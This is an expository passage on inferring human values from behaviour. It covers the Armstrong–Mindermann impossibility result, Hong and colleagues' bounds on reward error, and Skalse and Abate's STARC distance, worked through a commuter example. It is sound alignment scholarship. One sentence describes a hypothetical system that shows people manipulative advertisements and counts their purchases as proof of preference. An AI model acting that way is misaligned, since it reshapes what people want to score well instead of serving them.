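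They also compare their theorem with an argument by David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption. Here behaviour is the "is" and the reward function takes the place of the "ought". The comparison is a little loose, since what a woman wants is presumably a fact about her, whether or not she ought to want it. But the same kind of gap appears in the probabilities. To work out how likely a policy is under a given reward function, the learner has to average over planners:

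P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

and the behaviour does not supply P(p), the probability of each planner before any evidence comes in.

### Whether simplicity can choose

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. The theory that a driver always picks the worst option seems contrived, so one might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

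They prove that the degenerate explanations are always close to the simplest. The shortest program for any compatible pair needs only a few more symbols to apply its planner to its reward function, which yields the policy, and a few more to turn that policy into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, this last step only has to check whether an action is the one the policy would take. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair, however complicated the person is.

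A similar proof covers reversed rewards. If the reward function's sign is flipped and the planner flips it back, the behaviour stays the same. The two flips take very little code, so if a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is short, another explanation of nearly the same length gets everything they want backwards.

Both proofs assume that the programming language is reasonable, which Armstrong and Mindermann define to mean that the wrapping and flipping operations each lengthen a program by at most a small number of symbols, c. They need this condition because simplicity depends on the language. Somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single symbol 0 and every rival is enormously long. They argue that ordinary languages meet the condition, since picking the best action takes little more than a loop and a comparison. What makes a language reasonable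 in general is an open problem.

Even with the condition, the proofs do not show that the competing explanations are equally simple. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a lead of 20 bits, less than three characters of ordinary text, means odds of about a million to one. If the sensible explanation happened to be the shortest, the prior could favour it heavily. But its lead over an explanation with the reward reversed would only reflect the choice of notation. Engineers often minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, and in a language built around that practice the reversed reward could have the lead. Data would not correct this because, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes, the odds between theories with identical predictions never change. This is harmless in forecasting, where either theory will do, but a machine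 that acts on the reward has to choose between them.

Much therefore depends on whether the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is not, and they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. One argument is that a sensible explanation has to contain a great deal of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of people's mistakes would have to give the size of this effect for each product and each person, which the degenerate explanations do not need to do.

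Another argument is that people's judgements about rationality vary. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choice in a puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any particular way of splitting a policy into preferences and biases therefore has to include choices that the policy leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thinkers have failed for thousands of years to find a simple rule. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues more briefly that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's full policy, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

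A description can settle more questions without being longer, so this argument is suggestive but not conclusive. The laws of physics may be the shortest description of the experiments people run, even though they also cover experiments that nobody runs. Similarly, if wants and habits produce the commuter's behaviour, the shortest program for her behaviour might contain them. The comparison with physics is limited, because physicists can run another experiment when two theories make different predictions, whereas compatible explanations all predict the same behaviour. There may also be nothing in a brain that corresponds to a single reward function, in which case the shortest program might not separate wants from mistakes. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the point about reversed rewards does not depend on it.

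Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time does not solve the problem. They also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This requirement excludes the three degenerate explanations but could allow a mixture of them, such as one in which the driver is indifferent at half the junctions and greedy at the others.

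### The assumptions people already share

A passenger who saw the commuter turn into the lane and then groan would say she had done it out of habit, and most people would agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can make such judgements. But their theorem applies to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share assumptions about mistakes and values that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These are *normative assumptions*. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman found that human judges agree, as one would expect if people share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine given a few of these assumptions and enough data could infer the rest.

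Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server cares only about winning the game. This assumption, along with some restrictions on the form the players' beliefs could take, let the researchers infer what the servers believed about their chances with each kind of serve. The study took the reward function as known and inferred the beliefs, which reverses the usual arrangement.

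An observer who assumes less about a person can learn less about their values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who assumes only that the person's average loss from inexperience shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn which action the person prefers in each situation, but in general nothing more about what the person wants. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead gives guarantees about the reward function itself, but it requires assuming that the person estimates the value of every option perfectly.

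A more ambitious candidate is *resource rationality*, the idea that people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest building it into human models. It treats habit as a way of avoiding costly planning, which fits the commuter well. It also gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought. It counts against the anti-greedy driver, because always choosing the worst option is a bad use of any amount of brainpower. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised, but they do not prove it.

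Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered a related idea, that biases are good solutions to the problems of an ancestral environment. They thought it extremely difficult to carry out, and objected that it confuses human goals with what evolution selected for. A model in which people are limited only by the effort of thinking avoids the second criticism. But it still has to specify how much effort each kind of thinking takes, and its starting point, that people are mostly sensible, is a normative assumption. Algorithms that learn people's biases from data also need a starting assumption of this kind.

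Engineers might not have to write all these assumptions down. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need little more than a reference to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that language models, by imitating human text, appear to learn how people use words such as "helpful". Text is behaviour too, so the theorem still applies, and trusting what people write about mistakes is itself an assumption. But it is far shorter than a catalogue of biases, and more people would accept it. Its weakness is that cultures and individuals disagree about what counts as a mistake. A machine that learned from one group could therefore split a person's behaviour into values and mistakes differently from a machine that learned from another.

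### Speech, brains and experiments

Another response is to collect a different kind of evidence. For example, the commuter could say that she prefers the motorway and turns off without thinking. But Christiano's table already contains her words, and every explanation can accommodate them. The greedy explanation still fits if she also wants to say such things. Hardly anyone would believe this, because people assume that speakers are usually sincere and know something about themselves. That assumption is reasonable but not entirely safe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed what people said about their own values, and other work on people's blindness to their own biases.

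Evidence from inside the brain can reveal more than behaviour does, because two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house that only a pair of tens in her opponent's hand could beat. Her opponent has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have two tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his confidence means he will win. Both reward functions lead her to call, even though they are exact opposites.

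If the player were a computer program, we could read its code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from the opponent's manner and call if it was below a half. But the code shows what she wants only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and brains have no such labels. Steven Byrnes, commenting on a post by Armstrong, guessed that even a perfect brain model would be no use without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. The theorem is about behaviour alone, so it does not apply to brain data, but inferring values from brain data still requires assumptions about which processes in the brain count as wanting.

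A third source of evidence is intervention, in which the observer changes the person's situation to see how they respond. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a simulated user who repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. The observer sees the picks but not the results. Suppose the user overlooks one success in five. An option that succeeds 50 per cent of the time will seem to succeed 40 per cent of the time, and the user will behave exactly like someone who sees every result correctly and whose option has a 40 per cent success rate. Biechy and colleagues prove that no amount of observation can distinguish the two. In their simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 picks did no better than chance.

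The result is more hopeful for confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer repeatedly forces an option the user favours to fail. An unbiased user gives up on the option, while a biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. If the user starts out confident enough in the option, a finite run of forced failures identifies the bias as reliably as the observer likes. In the simulations, separating the two types almost completely took 16 rounds when the observer could dictate the picks and 27 when the observer could interfere only with options the user chose freely. The method fails for a user who only overlooks successes, because that user sees forced failures the same way as anybody else.

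Nobody has tried this on real people. Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would drive users away, and that fabricating outcomes should be prohibited. Their guarantees hold only for the kinds of user their model allows.

This only partly answers Armstrong and Mindermann, because the impossibility that Biechy and colleagues prove is milder. It arises from hiding the results from the observer, and a simulated observer who was given the results could tell the biased user from the clear-sighted one. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already has a complete policy, which includes the person's response to every possible intervention, so experiments would add nothing. It must still separate the person's values from their biases. Biechy and colleagues can do this because their model assumes that users want successes. A customer who returns to a café after sixteen bad coffees may be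 deceiving himself about the coffee or may like the owner, but their model excludes the second explanation.

So an intervention can be very informative once the observer makes a normative assumption. For example, if the observer assumes that the commuter wants to arrive on time, an intervention can show whether she takes the detour because of a false belief about the traffic.

### When there may be no exact fact to find

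This all assumes that a correct split exists. Christiano suspects that cognitive scientists may eventually conclude that the question "wasn't well defined". The experiment with social security numbers shows how that could happen. If an irrelevant number changes what a man will pay for chocolate, it may be distorting a true price he already had in mind, or he may have had no exact price until somebody asked, and the number influenced the one he made up.

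Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences out of reasons and values. In their account, a person judges the options by several standards, such as beauty or health, weighs those judgements against one another where possible, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails. For example, someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom may neither prefer one option nor regard them as equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in real people's preferences. A reward function cannot represent these gaps because it gives every option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

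*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences through interaction, so a machine that aims to satisfy their preferences also changes them. If success means satisfying the preferences that people express, a system that shapes what they want can score as well as one that respects it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then takes their purchases as proof that they like the product. Calling the advertisements manipulative already requires a view about which purchases were mistakes.

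*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI researchers for largely adopting the idea of inferring values from behaviour without considering alternatives. Constructed preferences strengthen that criticism, but they also somewhat weaken the original objection. Where no exact value exists, failing to recover one is not an error, and Christiano asked only for a reasonable approximation. A learner could still be wrong, for example by concluding that the commuter enjoys traffic jams, even though she may have no settled view on how many minutes a river view is worth.

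The richer account of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues does not make inference easier either. It has more hidden parts than a planner and a reward function, and they accept that decisions alone may not reveal those parts. They conclude that reward learning suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on a single scale, a limit similar to Christiano's. For broader tasks, they want machines to follow standards that the people affected have agreed on for a particular role, such as assistant. *Position* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target but warns that people with harmful values could agree on harmful standards. It proposes minimum requirements that no agreement may override. Under either proposal, people would have to argue openly about normative assumptions that an engineer can otherwise build into a learning algorithm without noticing.

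## The case that small modelling errors do little damage

Suppose there is a correct way to separate what a person wants from the mistakes they make, and a researcher's normative assumptions come close to it. The researcher's human model will still be slightly wrong, and according to premise 3 of the objection, a slight error can ruin the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved one theorem that supports this premise and another that supports the reply that small errors do little damage. If the assumptions behind the second theorem usually hold, better models of people will reliably lead to better inferred rewards.

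### How to measure the two errors

Hong and colleagues represent a reward function as a list of numbers, θ, such as the weights on minutes, hills and river views. Their reward error is the sum of the squared differences between the entries in the true list, θ*, and the corresponding entries in the inferred list, θ̂. At the commuter's fork, the list has one entry, the gap in value between the motorway and the lane. The true gap is 1.0. A learner that ignores her habit infers −0.5, so its reward error is 1.5², or 2.25.

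They measure the error in the human model in two ways, both based on the KL divergence from the person's real policy to the policy the model predicts for the same reward. The *worst-case divergence* is the largest value across all situations and all rewards the person might have. The *weighted divergence* uses only the person's true reward and averages over situations, weighting each by how often the person meets it. A model that predicts the commuter well on ordinary mornings but badly when the bridge is closed has a small weighted divergence and a large worst-case one.

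Both measures assess how well the model predicts the person's behaviour when it is given the correct reward. The learner instead searches for whichever reward makes the predictions most accurate. For the commuter with the habit, the best-fitting reward predicts her behaviour perfectly, while the true reward gives a divergence of 0.273.

### A tiny bias with an enormous effect

The negative result, their Theorem 2, is that an arbitrarily small bias, even by the worst-case measure, can produce an arbitrarily large reward error. The proof uses a bandit, a task with a single situation and no later consequences, and depends on the probability of one action.

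Suppose a person's true reward is θ* = 0 and they take a given action exactly 50 per cent of the time. The learner's model predicts 50.1 per cent for a reward of 0 and 50 per cent for a reward of 1,000. The KL divergence at the true reward is 0.000002, so the model is almost perfect. But a learner with plenty of data will choose 1,000, because that value fits the data exactly, and its squared error will be a million. If the rival reward were further from 0, the squared error would be larger but the divergence would stay the same.

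Hong and colleagues call this example contrived. They made the bias adversarial, designing it to do as much damage as possible, and the example requires a task in which very different rewards lead to almost the same behaviour. There is no reason to expect a real bias to occur exactly where it would do the most damage.

Still, very different rewards can lead to similar behaviour in less artificial tasks. In Steinhardt and Evans's example of the 99 boring days, two wrong predictions were enough to make the learner choose the wrong motive, although nobody had introduced those errors deliberately. Theorem 2 is therefore weak evidence about how often small errors do great damage, but it shows when they can.

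### The condition for a guarantee

The positive result, Theorem 3, excludes such cases by assuming *strong log-concavity*. If we plot −log of an action's predicted probability against θ, the height of the curve shows how poorly each reward explains that action. The model is strongly log-concave with constant c if the curve bends upwards everywhere, with a second derivative of at least c (in every direction, if θ has several entries). When c is large, changing the reward soon makes the predictions noticeably worse, whereas in the bandit the curve is nearly flat between 0 and 1,000.

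Under this assumption, the theorem gives the bound

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × KL(human ‖ model at the true reward),

where the KL term is the weighted divergence. Halving the divergence halves the bound. Because the reward error is a squared distance, the distance itself shrinks more slowly, and the divergence has to fall to a quarter to halve it.

Two corollaries apply the bound to particular biases. The first covers a person who plans with false beliefs about where actions lead, such as a driver who thinks the bridge jams more often than it does. The reward error is at most proportional to the difference between the probabilities the person believes and those the learner assumes. The second covers a person who is more short-sighted than the learner assumes, and the reward error is then at most proportional to the difference in discount factors.

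The reasoning behind both is similar. A wrong belief or discount factor changes Q, the long-run value of each action, by a limited amount. Under the Boltzmann model, each action's log probability then changes by at most 2β times that amount, which also limits the KL divergence.

A proportional error can still be large when people plan far ahead. If each step is worth at most 1, the discounted total can reach 50 with a discount factor of 0.98 and 100 with a factor of 0.99. An error of 0.01 in the assumed discount factor could therefore change a Q value by as much as 50.

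Neither corollary covers Alice, the procrastinator, because no single discount factor describes her. Even with her true reward, the noisy-but-rational model predicts her delay badly, so its divergence from her behaviour is probably large. The divergence is probably also large in the worst case in Freedman and colleagues' simulations, where a robot misjudged which routes a person had considered. The robot's mistake is easy to describe, but even with the person's true reward, it would have predicted a completely different route. Theorem 3 does not rule out large reward errors in cases like these, because the modelling errors are large by the theorem's measure.

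### Why the bound holds

With unlimited data, the argument needs only three steps. Let h be the person's real policy and m(θ) the policy that the learner's model predicts for a reward θ. The learner's average loss is

L(θ) = average of −log m(θ), over what the person really does,

and maximum likelihood chooses the θ̂ that minimises it.

The first step uses the curvature. The loss is lowest at θ̂ and bends upwards by at least c in every direction, so any reward far from θ̂ must have a much higher loss. For the true reward, this means

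(c/2) × ‖θ* − θ̂‖² ≤ L(θ*) − L(θ̂),

where the double bars stand for distance.

The next step rewrites the right-hand side. The loss at any reward is the KL divergence from the person's behaviour to the prediction, plus a term for the randomness of the person's own behaviour. That term is the same for every reward and cancels, leaving

L(θ*) − L(θ̂) = KL(h ‖ m(θ*)) − KL(h ‖ m(θ̂)).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this identity for whole journeys.

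Finally, a KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the one at θ̂ cannot make the right-hand side smaller. Multiplying by 2/c gives the bound. The argument requires only the learner's model to be log-concave and assumes nothing about the shape of the person's real policy. The curve for each separate action need not bend upwards, as long as the average of these curves does.

Hong and colleagues' published proof contains a mistake. It treats a second expectation, which compares the person's policy with the model's at the fitted reward, as a KL divergence. But the actions come from a person with the true reward rather than the fitted reward, so the expectation is not a KL divergence and can be negative.

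This happens in the habit example. If the commuter's gap really were −0.5, she would, given her habit, take the motorway 12 per cent of the time, while the model predicts 38 per cent. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio between these two policies over what she actually does gives −0.22. A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the published step is wrong, but the three-step argument establishes the same inequality for unlimited data.

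With limited data, the bound needs an extra term for chance. Without it, the bound would be zero whenever the human model is perfect, because the KL term is then zero, but a learner that watches the commuter for only ten mornings can still easily be wrong. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour provide a suitable term for rewards that are weighted sums of features. They prove that, even when the human model is wrong, the squared distance between the learner's estimate and the best-fitting reward, weighted by the curvature, shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded journeys.

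### The bound at the fork

At the fork, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability that the commuter takes the motorway. It is greatest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5. If the learner knows that the gap is between −1 and 1, the curvature is smallest at the ends of that range, where p is 0.27 or 0.73, so c is about 0.197.

The KL term is 0.273, so the bound on the squared error is (2/0.197) × 0.273, or 2.78. The actual squared error is 2.25, which is close to the bound, and for small biases in this example the bound is almost exact. But a squared error of 2.78 corresponds to a distance of 1.67, so a learner could infer a gap as low as −0.67 and still be within the bound. The learner here does infer that she prefers the lane. To guarantee that it gets the direction of her preference right, the KL term would have to be below about 0.098.

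The result depends heavily on the range of rewards the learner considers. If the gap can be anywhere between −5 and 5, p can be as high as 0.993, where the curvature is only 0.0066, and the bound rises to about 82. The largest possible squared error is 36, from inferring −5 when the truth is 1, so a bound of 82 doesn't rule out any inference in the range. The KL term would have to be below 0.0033 to guarantee the right direction, which means a habit worth no more than about 0.18.

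| Range of gaps considered | Smallest curvature, c | Bound on squared error | Largest possible squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.197 | 2.78 | 4 | 2.25 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.0066 | about 82 | 36 | 2.25 |

The larger bound partly reflects a real danger, even though widening the range leaves the learner's answer unchanged at −0.5. If the commuter's habit favoured the motorway by 3.76, instead of favouring the lane, the modelling error would be the same size by Hong and colleagues' measure, with a KL divergence of 0.273 at the true reward. But the learner would infer a gap of 4.76, and its squared error would be about 14, six times larger than before. This learner would choose the right road, but it would give up far too much of something else to keep her on it.

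Strong preferences barely differ in the behaviour they produce. Raising the gap from 0 to 1 increases the commuter's chance of taking the motorway from 50 to 73 per cent, but raising it from 5 to 6 increases that chance only from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent. A small error in modelling her slips can therefore cause a large error in inferring what she wants. Suppose that on one morning in a hundred she is distracted and picks a road at random, and the learner's model omits this. The learner then infers a gap of 0.99 if her true gap is 1, but only 4.9 if it is 6.

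Researchers who train chatbots on people's comparisons have the same difficulty, because the standard model of those comparisons uses the same formula. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an error in the reward can exceed the error in the predicted choices by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Wide ranges are common in practice, the paper adds, for example when a question has one correct answer and people nearly always choose it. Earlier guarantees about how much data a learner needs are then too loose to be useful.

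Chen and colleagues remedy this by choosing more informative comparisons. Their algorithm compares each new output with one from a recent version of the model instead of a weak early version. The two outputs are then closer in quality, so people's choices are less predictable and reveal more. They prove that the amount of data required then grows only polynomially with the reward range. They assume that the model of human choice is correct, so they do not address misspecification directly. But close comparisons should also help with systematic errors such as the distracted mornings, because they keep the learner where the curvature is high.

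### Why a good fit is not enough

To use the bound, a researcher needs the KL divergence between the person and the model at the true reward, which is the reward the researcher is trying to find. The data give only the divergence at the fitted reward, and this can be zero when the divergence at the true reward is large, as it is for the commuter with the habit. If the model would predict the person well given the true reward, Theorem 3 guarantees that the inferred reward will be close to it, but no amount of successful prediction can show that this condition holds.

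Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, explain that when a model is wrong, its estimates converge to what economists call *pseudo-true values*, which fit the data best but often differ from the quantities economists care about. They also found that Bayesian decision-makers come to believe the pseudo-true value only under special starting assumptions, which small changes can upset. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the corresponding point about rewards. When people do not behave as the model assumes, the fitted reward is still well defined but need not be the one they have. For the commuter, the pseudo-true gap is −0.5, and the rapid convergence that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove is to this value.

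In the maximum causal entropy model, when the bonus for unpredictability has a weight of 1, the KL divergence at the true reward equals how far a person falls short of the best achievable total of reward plus bonus. At the fork, the best total is 1.313 and the commuter's habit gives her 1.040, a shortfall of 0.273. The bound is therefore most useful for people who do nearly as well, by their own values, as the model predicts.

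*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a related guarantee about how much reward a machine loses when it acts on what it learned. If the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes, the loss increases by at most an amount proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall. This supports Hong and colleagues' view that moderate errors can have moderate effects, using a measure closer to what people would care about. The guarantee also depends on the true reward, since nobody can calculate a person's shortfall without knowing what the person was trying to achieve.

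Researchers could estimate the KL term by studying people in tasks where the reward is known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) recommends collecting such data, but for training a learner rather than checking this bound. To apply the estimate more widely, researchers would have to assume that people depart from the model in the same way when nobody has set the task for them, which is harder to believe for planning a city than for playing a video game.

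### When planning removes the curvature

A single choice between two roads satisfies the curvature condition as long as the range of rewards is limited, but longer tasks may not. Suppose the commuter can take the high street or the ring road, which are equally good except that the high street passes a bakery. Stopping there is worth θ to her, and driving past is worth nothing. A Boltzmann driver expects to make later choices perfectly, so she values the high street at θ if θ is positive and at 0 if it is negative.

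If she dislikes the bakery, she therefore takes the high street half the time, however strong the dislike. The learner cannot tell from her choice of road whether the bakery is worth −0.1 or −10 to her. The learner's loss is flat for all negative θ, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. If her true θ is 1, the loss is also not convex at zero, where it changes from flat to falling. Recording whether she stops at the bakery would remove the flat stretch but would not make the loss convex.

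The maximum causal entropy model avoids this problem because its soft maximum has no sharp corner. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average loss under this model is convex. They also prove that the curvature of the loss shrinks at most exponentially as the reward moves away from a given point. At the fork, the curvature falls by a factor of about 30 as the gap grows from 1 to 5.

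Their guarantee about the shape of the loss applies to the average over unlimited data. When chance affects where actions lead and the record is short, the loss may not be convex. In their example, a two-step task with one recorded journey, two candidate rewards have losses of 1.29 and 1.48, but the reward halfway between them has a loss of 1.64. A learner that adjusts its estimate in small steps could get stuck on the wrong side of this rise. The procedure that matches feature totals does not have this problem. It gives the same answer as maximum likelihood when the data are unlimited or the outcomes are certain, but can give a different one when a short record includes chance events.

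A loss that never bends downwards may still be flat in some directions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that no amount of data from an environment can reveal the part of the reward that lies in a flat direction there. For example, paying the commuter for reaching a junction and charging her the same amount for leaving it, adjusted for discounting, has no effect on her decisions. Changing the reward for a place she can never reach also has no effect, but it would matter if a new bridge made the place reachable. Theorem 3 assumes that c is positive, and so assumes that this identifiability problem does not arise.

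These difficulties can arise even in small tasks. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid. They also leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in typical tasks. Skalse and Abate object to this gap and to the use of squared distance to measure reward error.

### The experiments

The theory leaves open how often its condition holds, but experiments can show what happens in particular tasks. Hong and colleagues used three gridworlds, small maps that a simulated person crosses square by square, and Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player gently lands a spacecraft. Because the demonstrators were simulated, the researchers knew their true reward and bias. They could then vary how far the learner's human model was from the demonstrator's real behaviour and measure the resulting reward error.

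Consistent with the reassuring theorem, the inferred reward became more accurate as the human model did. The sudden, enormous errors of the adversarial bandit were not typical of the ordinary biases in these tasks. This could not have been predicted from the bound alone, because it limits only the worst-case error, and when c is tiny it allows almost any error. The experiments indicate that inference can work better than the worst case.

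Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people, and more accurate human models again led to more accurate inferred rewards. This test is more persuasive than one with programmed mistakes, since real players may combine several biases at once. But measuring reward error requires a known reward for comparison, so the researchers tested how well a learner recovers the goal of an assigned task. The result does not show how well the same methods would recover people's own values, which are harder to state and about which people may disagree.

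In every experiment, the learner inferred a single number and was given the rest of the reward function, which makes the problem much easier. A learner with one unknown cannot mistake a taste for river views for a dislike of hills, because only one of them is unknown. It also cannot make the kind of error that leads the half-asleep commuter's machine to undervalue her road relative to her restaurant. With many unknowns, the bound depends on the direction in which the data are least informative, and adding a feature to the reward can add a direction in which they provide almost no information.

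The later paper *Supervised Reward Inference* cites Hong and colleagues as evidence that reward inference can be highly brittle when the human model is wrong, and uses this to argue for learning the link between behaviour and rewards from examples. That reading fits Theorem 2 better than it fits the experiments. The experiments inferred one unknown number, and a moderately wrong model usually gave a moderately wrong answer. Hong and colleagues report neither a measured value of c nor an experiment for a reward with hundreds of unknown weights, inferred from people pursuing their own aims.

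## The case that small modelling errors can reverse the result

Hong and colleagues measure how far the numbers in an inferred reward function are from the true ones. But a machine needs those numbers only to compare policies, and it can rank policies wrongly even when the numbers are nearly right. Skalse and Abate therefore ask which errors in the human model preserve the correct ranking. They find that some errors are harmless at any size, but that others can reverse the ranking even when arbitrarily small.

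### Errors that do no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023) set two standards for an inferred reward function. The weaker one requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward function. The stricter one requires it to rank every pair of policies the same way, which matters when the best policy is unavailable and a machine must choose among the others. A human model is robust to a bias if a learner using the model infers a reward function that meets the standard, whatever the true reward function of the person with that bias.

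A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can meet the weaker standard even if the person has many kinds of bias. The person only has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For example, a commuter might take the better road on 90 per cent of mornings, however much better it is. A learner that assumes β = 1 will always infer a gap of 2.2, which is in the right direction but usually the wrong size. The commuter with the habit does not meet the condition, because she takes the worse road on most mornings.

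Under the stricter standard, the Boltzmann model tolerates an error of any size in β but no other error. The half-asleep commuter shows how the two standards differ. A machine that overlooked her drowsiness at the fork would still pick the better option in each place, but it would give up the road for the restaurant when she would rather keep the road. If she had been equally drowsy in both places, both gaps would have shrunk by the same factor and the ranking would still have been correct.

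One rule accounts for these results. A model is robust to a bias exactly when the biased person behaves as an unbiased person would with a reward function equivalent to their own. Extra noise is harmless because it has the same effect as shrinking every reward by the same factor, which does not change any ranking.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give a reason to expect the same of many other models. Suppose that multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changed a person's behaviour. Repeatedly halving the rewards would then bring them as close to zero as we liked without changing the behaviour. If small changes in reward also caused only small changes in behaviour, every reward function would have to produce the same behaviour as no reward at all. A useful model in which behaviour changes smoothly must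 therefore respond to the scale of rewards, and it is natural for such a model to tolerate errors that have the same effect as changing that scale.

Maximum causal entropy likewise tolerates any error in α, the weight on unpredictability. But a learner that uses the Boltzmann model can misread a driver who follows maximum causal entropy, even though the two formulas look alike. Suppose the ring road is worth 0.5 to her, and the high street leads to two car parks worth 0 each. With α = 1 and no discounting, the choice between two equally good car parks adds a bonus of log 2, or 0.69, to the high street. She therefore takes the high street 55 per cent of the time, although the ring road is better, and a Boltzmann learner wrongly concludes that she prefers the high street.

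The optimality model tolerates no misspecification under either standard. It assumes that whatever a person does is the best thing to do. When a person is biased, the model either cannot explain their behaviour or wrongly infers that the biased actions are best. Under the stricter standard, the model usually fails even when people are optimal, because reward functions with the same best policy can differ in how they rank all the other policies.

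None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount factor or in the *dynamics*, the probabilities of each action's outcomes. In 2023, Skalse and Abate thought this might not matter much in practice, because the inferred ranking would presumably be similar to the true one if the assumed values were nearly right. They could not test this with their two standards, which classify a result only as right or wrong.

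### Measuring how wrong a ranking is

Squared error, the measure Hong and colleagues use for the distance between reward functions, is a misleading guide to how wrong a ranking is. Suppose the motorway is better for the commuter by 0.001 and the machine infers that the lane is better by 0.001. The squared error in the gap is only 0.000004, but the machine always chooses the wrong road. If the motorway is better by 1 and the machine infers that it is better by 10, the squared error is 81, but the machine always chooses the right road. In general, a tiny reward function R and its negative, −R, are very close together but rank all policies in opposite orders.

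A better distance has to ignore differences that cannot affect the ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

- *Scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- *Potential shaping* pays the person for entering a state and charges them for leaving it, with an adjustment for discounting.
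- *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. If the bridge jams one day in five, adding 1 to the reward for a clear crossing and taking 4 from the reward for a jammed one leaves the average the same.

The STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison", removes all three before comparing two reward functions. It first replaces each function with the version whose numbers have the smallest sum of squares, out of all those that shaping and redistribution can produce. It then divides that version by its length, which removes the scale. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results, so it lies between 0 and 1.

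Suppose the motorway at the fork is worth 3 and the lane 2. Adding the same amount to both changes nothing, so we can subtract 2.5 from each to get the smallest version, 0.5 and −0.5. Dividing this by its length gives 0.71 and −0.71. Any other reward function that favours the motorway gives the same pair, and any that favours the lane gives −0.71 and 0.71.

A STARC distance of 0 therefore means that two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. The distance is 0.5 when one of them is indifferent between all policies and the other is not, but two reward functions that both express preferences can also be 0.5 apart. If three roads are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the learner swaps the values of the best two, the true and inferred rewards are exactly 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between reward functions that are nearly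 at right angles, and so roughly unrelated, but under their formula such functions are about 0.71 apart. An error of 0.5 is thus somewhat milder than their description suggests, though still large enough to make the machine choose the wrong road.

Skalse and Abate justify the STARC distance by proving that worst-case regret is low exactly when the distance is small, and that any other distance with this property matches it up to constant factors. Regret here is measured as a fraction of the difference between the best and worst policies, so a complete reversal counts as 1 even if the commuter barely cares which road she takes.

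Measuring the distance between reward functions makes the rule about harmless biases a matter of degree. The Boltzmann model keeps the STARC error below a given limit only if, whatever reward function the biased person has, they behave as an unbiased person would with a reward function within that limit of their own. A limit of 0.1 allows a bias that has the same effect as changing the part of the reward that affects the ranking by about a fifth of its size. A habit of fixed strength fails this condition because it can overwhelm a weak preference, even if it has little effect on a strong one.

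### One morning in 2,000

In their 2024 paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate call a human model continuous if small changes in the reward function cause only small changes in behaviour, as in both exponential models. They prove that no continuous model can guarantee a STARC error below 1 when people's behaviour may differ from the model's predictions, however small the difference.

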